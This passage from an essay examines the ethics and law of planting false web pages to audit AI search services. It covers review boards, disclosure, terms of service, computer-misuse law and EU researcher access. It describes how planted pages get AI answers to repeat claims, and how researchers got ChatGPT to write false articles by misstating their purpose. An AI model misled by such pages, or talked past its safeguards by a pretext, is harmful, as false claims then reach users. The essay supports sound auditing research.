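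The researchers apologised on 24 April. Kernel developers had to re-examine the university's past contributions, and found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The advisory board's report, summarised in LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, recommended an internal review of patches before submission and a guide to good practice for researchers.

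The symposium's programme committee also investigated and concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people other than its direct subjects, whether or not the maintainers counted as subjects. It thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have given evidence at least as good with much less risk. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

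The committee found scientific faults too. The paper's account of the experiment was ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and the results didn't support its main claims. The maintainers had accepted no buggy patch, so the experiment hadn't shown that one could get in. Three patches were also far too few to estimate how often maintainers would accept one. The experiment had therefore produced very little knowledge for the extra work it gave developers.

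A planted page shares some of these faults, depending on where the auditor publishes it.

| Fault in the Linux experiment | Planted page on the auditor's own site | Planted paper on a preprint server |
|---|---|---|
| People took part without agreeing | Yes, the readers | Yes, the readers and the server's staff |
| Researchers used false identities | Only if the page has an invented author | Usually |
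| Reviewers wasted their time | No | Yes |
| Critical software was at risk | No | No |
| Researchers didn't debrief everyone | Yes, because they can't identify the readers | Yes |
| A safer method was available | Often | Often |

The bixonimania papers resemble the Linux patches most closely, because they used invented authors and someone else's publishing system.

The Linux maintainers were able to block the buggy patches before they reached the public, and they blocked all three. With a planted page, only the AI service can keep the claim from reaching people who ask about it, and the audit succeeds when the service fails to do so. A planted page is worse in this respect, but the possible damage is usually much smaller. A hidden kernel bug could expose millions of computers to attack, whereas a false belief about a hot-dog championship would harm almost nobody.

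### Why review boards find no human subjects

The American definition quoted in *The Menlo Report* treats a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains data "about" them through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. In a planted-content audit, the data are about ChatGPT or Google. A stranger who believes the page and acts on it isn't a subject, even if seriously harmed, because the auditor obtains no data about them. The Linux maintainers were more plausibly subjects because they read and answered the researchers' messages, but the symposium's committee never agreed on whether they were.

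A review board exists mainly to protect the people being studied, and it can't examine every website a computer scientist creates. This becomes a problem when others treat "no review required" as a finding that a study is safe.

Chen and colleagues asked the review board at KAUST, a science and technology university in Saudi Arabia, about "Fetch, Read, Reuse". The board confirmed that the study involved no human data or samples and did not require review. That seems right for this study. The planted pages contained made-up prose and codes rather than believable falsehoods, and the errors the team created affected only its own servers. On other people's websites, the team requested only public pages, files and counters, and collected no personal data. It loaded each homepage every ten minutes for a day and read each counter every five minutes. It left out sites whose robots.txt file disallowed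 its program or the AI companies' fetchers.

But the board's reason would also apply to an audit that planted a false asthma cure, because that audit wouldn't collect human data either. Nobody would then have to ask whether a parent might believe the claim, how long the page would stay up, or whether a simulation could replace it. *The Menlo Report* recommends considering whether research could harm people, not only whether it has human subjects.

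The data-void study contains the kind of inconsistency an outside reviewer might catch. Guerra and colleagues describe many sensible precautions in their ethics section but don't mention a review board. They write that they tied their news pages only to harmless events, such as conferences, and avoided reinforcing conspiracy theories. Yet their list of pages includes an invented claim about wealthy clients and the acrylic-nail trade, tied to coverage of the Epstein case. Other pages presented AI regulation as a "global control grid" built by technology companies, 5G networks as a tool for moving people to the countryside, and audits of election technology as a way to hide vote manipulation. Four of the nine answers about the control grid cited the planted page.

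The team presumably judged these claims too odd to cause harm. An outsider might have objected that believers in similar theories wouldn't find them odd, and that the team could easily have replaced four of the 56 pages.

### Telling the company first

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the company responsible, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline prevents the company from ignoring the report indefinitely.

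USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it unless they have strong reasons to wait. IEEE S&P requires them to report it by the date authors respond to reviewers, except in unusual cases. Both rules apply only if the finding is a vulnerability. The two large audits of 2026 took different approaches.

Chen and colleagues used no disclosure period, arguing that their findings, such as answers from outdated copies of pages, described how AI services treat publishers and users and were not security flaws. They had a fairly good basis for this. The riskiest possibility was that a service might reuse one customer's personalised page to answer another customer, and they tested for this and found no such leak.

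Advance notice could also have spoiled their results. Midway through the study, Anthropic changed how it handled some stored pages. If the team had sent Anthropic its early findings before then, nobody could have told whether the company would have made the change anyway. An auditor who wants the company's comments can send it the results after collecting the last answer but before publishing.

Guerra and colleagues did report a vulnerability to OpenAI, though a different one from the one their paper is about. While collecting answers in September and October 2025, they noticed that ChatGPT's website sent the user's browser a hidden record of each conversation. The record listed ChatGPT's search queries, the pages it had retrieved and those it had cited. It also contained settings from an internal program that determined whether more searching was necessary. Any logged-in user could read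 the record with their browser's built-in developer tools.

OpenAI first classified the report as informational. After the team sent examples from different dates, the company confirmed that it had exposed internal data by mistake. It removed the most sensitive parts and said it was working on the rest. It deliberately left the search queries and lists of pages visible because the website uses them to display answers. These would help a manipulator most, since they show which searches a planted page needs to match. They are also very useful to honest auditors, who otherwise have to guess why a page didn't appear.

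The team describes no similar report about its main finding, that planted content reached nearly a third of answers.

### Whether a company can fix a repeated claim

A typical software vulnerability is a specific mistake, such as a program that fails to check a password. The company corrects the mistake, and honest users lose nothing. But when an AI search service repeats a planted claim, it has found the only page on a topic and summarised it, which is what it should do when the page is true. A rule against relying on single sources would block many planted claims, but it would also block true information that appears on only one page, such as a village museum's opening hours.

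Companies have treated wrong answers as a separate problem for similar reasons. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with what the model says, saying they aren't individual bugs that can be fixed directly. Google also excluded them from its 2025 AI bounty programme and asked people to report them through its products' feedback buttons.

A service can still fix a weakness that isn't a bug. It can tell users when only one page supports a claim, show who published that page, or demand better evidence for questions about health and money. Guerra and colleagues recommend stronger signals of this sort, but acknowledge that it may take human judgment to tell disinformation from an unusual but honest view.

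Whether to delay publication should depend on who would benefit from the delay. Marketers were using Germain's trick before he wrote about it, so a 90-day delay would mostly have kept the public from learning about it. If an auditor discovers that a particular piece of hidden text gets any page past Google's spam filter, the auditor should tell Google first, because early publication would help manipulators most and Google could probably fix the filter.

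### Fixes that work only on the test

A company that receives a planted page as evidence can block the page or correct the answer to that one question without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who then repeats only that question will get a good answer and may wrongly report that the service has improved. Google's answer about hot dogs changed while the hula-hooping police officers were still appearing, so retesting only the hot-dog question would have greatly overstated the improvement.

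The company may not be trying to cheat. Engineers often start with the example they were given, and publicity alone can change an answer.

Auditors can check whether a fix extends beyond the examples they reported by holding back part of the test. Suppose an auditor plants 40 similar pages, and a service repeats half of them. The auditor reports a random 20 to the company. After the company announces a fix, the service repeats none of the reported pages but still repeats nine of the other 20. If the fix had treated both groups alike, the chance of all nine being unreported pages would have been about 1 in 1,600, so the fix almost certainly covered little beyond the reported examples. If the rate of repetition had fallen equally in both groups, the cause might have been a general repair or an unrelated update.

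Holding pages back keeps false claims online longer. Harmless random codes avoid this problem if the fix concerns how the service finds or reads pages. If the test requires false claims, the auditor can plant the second 20 only after the company announces the fix, on a different website in case the company has blocked the first one. This weakens the comparison, because other things may have changed in the meantime, but it exposes readers to fewer false pages at a time.

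### Terms of service, spam rules and hosts

Publishing a page and asking a chatbot about it are separate acts, and the auditor may need permission for each.

The AI company's terms govern how researchers may question its product. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting answers automatically and bypassing its usage limits. Chen and colleagues complied by using the companies' APIs and typing questions into the apps by hand. Guerra and colleagues used ChatGPT's website and slowed down when OpenAI temporarily limited their accounts. When asking ChatGPT to write false articles, they also said the articles were for a literature assignment and must not contain disclaimers. This may have made ChatGPT more likely to write them, but it misrepresented the researchers' purpose.

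Breaking a company's terms is not always unethical, since a company could otherwise make criticism unethical by banning it in its terms. USENIX asks researchers to weigh the risks beforehand and decide whether breaking the terms is justified, and it accepts that they may have to leave the details out of the paper. It also wants the most junior members of a team to be free to refuse. This matters because a student who runs an audit from a personal account can lose the account.

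Google's spam policies apply to planted pages and now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. A page with a random code is hard to call manipulation, but a false article written to match a question looks just like the pages Google wants to remove. Google can penalise the whole site, so an auditor shouldn't put a false article on a university or newspaper website that other people depend on.

Website hosts have their own rules. GitHub, where the data-void team put 36 pages, prohibits false content that is likely to harm the public. That rule allows a trivial invention but not a dangerous one. Preprints.org can withdraw papers with fabricated data, so posting an invented study there breaks its rules. An auditor who rents a server and a domain has more freedom.

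### Computer-misuse law and protection for evaluators

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. An auditor who publishes a page on their own site isn't entering anyone else's computer. Asking ChatGPT a question uses OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI invites the public to ask.

For years, researchers worried that using a website in breach of its terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper described the main designs for algorithm audits, was among those who sued the government over this. He and his colleagues wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act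 narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, ruling that people who are allowed to see information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research or for merely breaking a website's terms. Its policy defines this research as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. Auditors who say they have found no security flaw, as Chen and colleagues did, may therefore be free of the duty to disclose but less clearly protected as security researchers. The part about terms of service should still help them. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress.

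Researchers who audit AI search can also face private lawsuits. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. An audit can therefore be lawful under the Act and still break a contract. A planted page can also lead to a defamation claim if it names a real person.

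In practice, an auditor is more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. It adds that companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, so that companies can't favour friendly researchers.

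The sequel, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), fits planted-content audits better because it covers many kinds of "flaws", not just security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a central body that passes reports to every company affected. Such a body would be useful if ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all repeated a planted claim, since companies that received separate reports might disagree about whether it counts as a bug.

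In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard promise of this kind for AI research. Adoption is voluntary, so an auditor still has to check whether the company under test has made such a promise and whether it covers wrong answers as well as security flaws. The company also can't consent on behalf of the people who read the planted page.

### Researcher access in the European Union

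The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Its strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms that the European Commission has designated as having over 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing have been designated since April 2023. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the duties apply only after designation, so auditors should check the Commission's current list.

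Article 40 of the act gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers at research organisations have been able to apply through a national regulator for a company's internal data, if they need it to study serious risks to the public. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The second kind is access to data that is already public on the service, and researchers at non-profit bodies can also qualify for it. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this second kind of access.

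Researchers with access to a search company's internal data could study directly what planted pages show only indirectly. For example, they could use Google's records to measure how often AI Overviews rely on a single unfamiliar website and how many people see those answers. They would be working from questions people really asked, without adding anything false to the web.

But an application takes time, the company can object that the data contain trade secrets, and most reporters don't qualify for internal data. Article 40 also gives only access to data, so a researcher whose application succeeds still has no special right to break a host's rules or plant a false page in Google's results.
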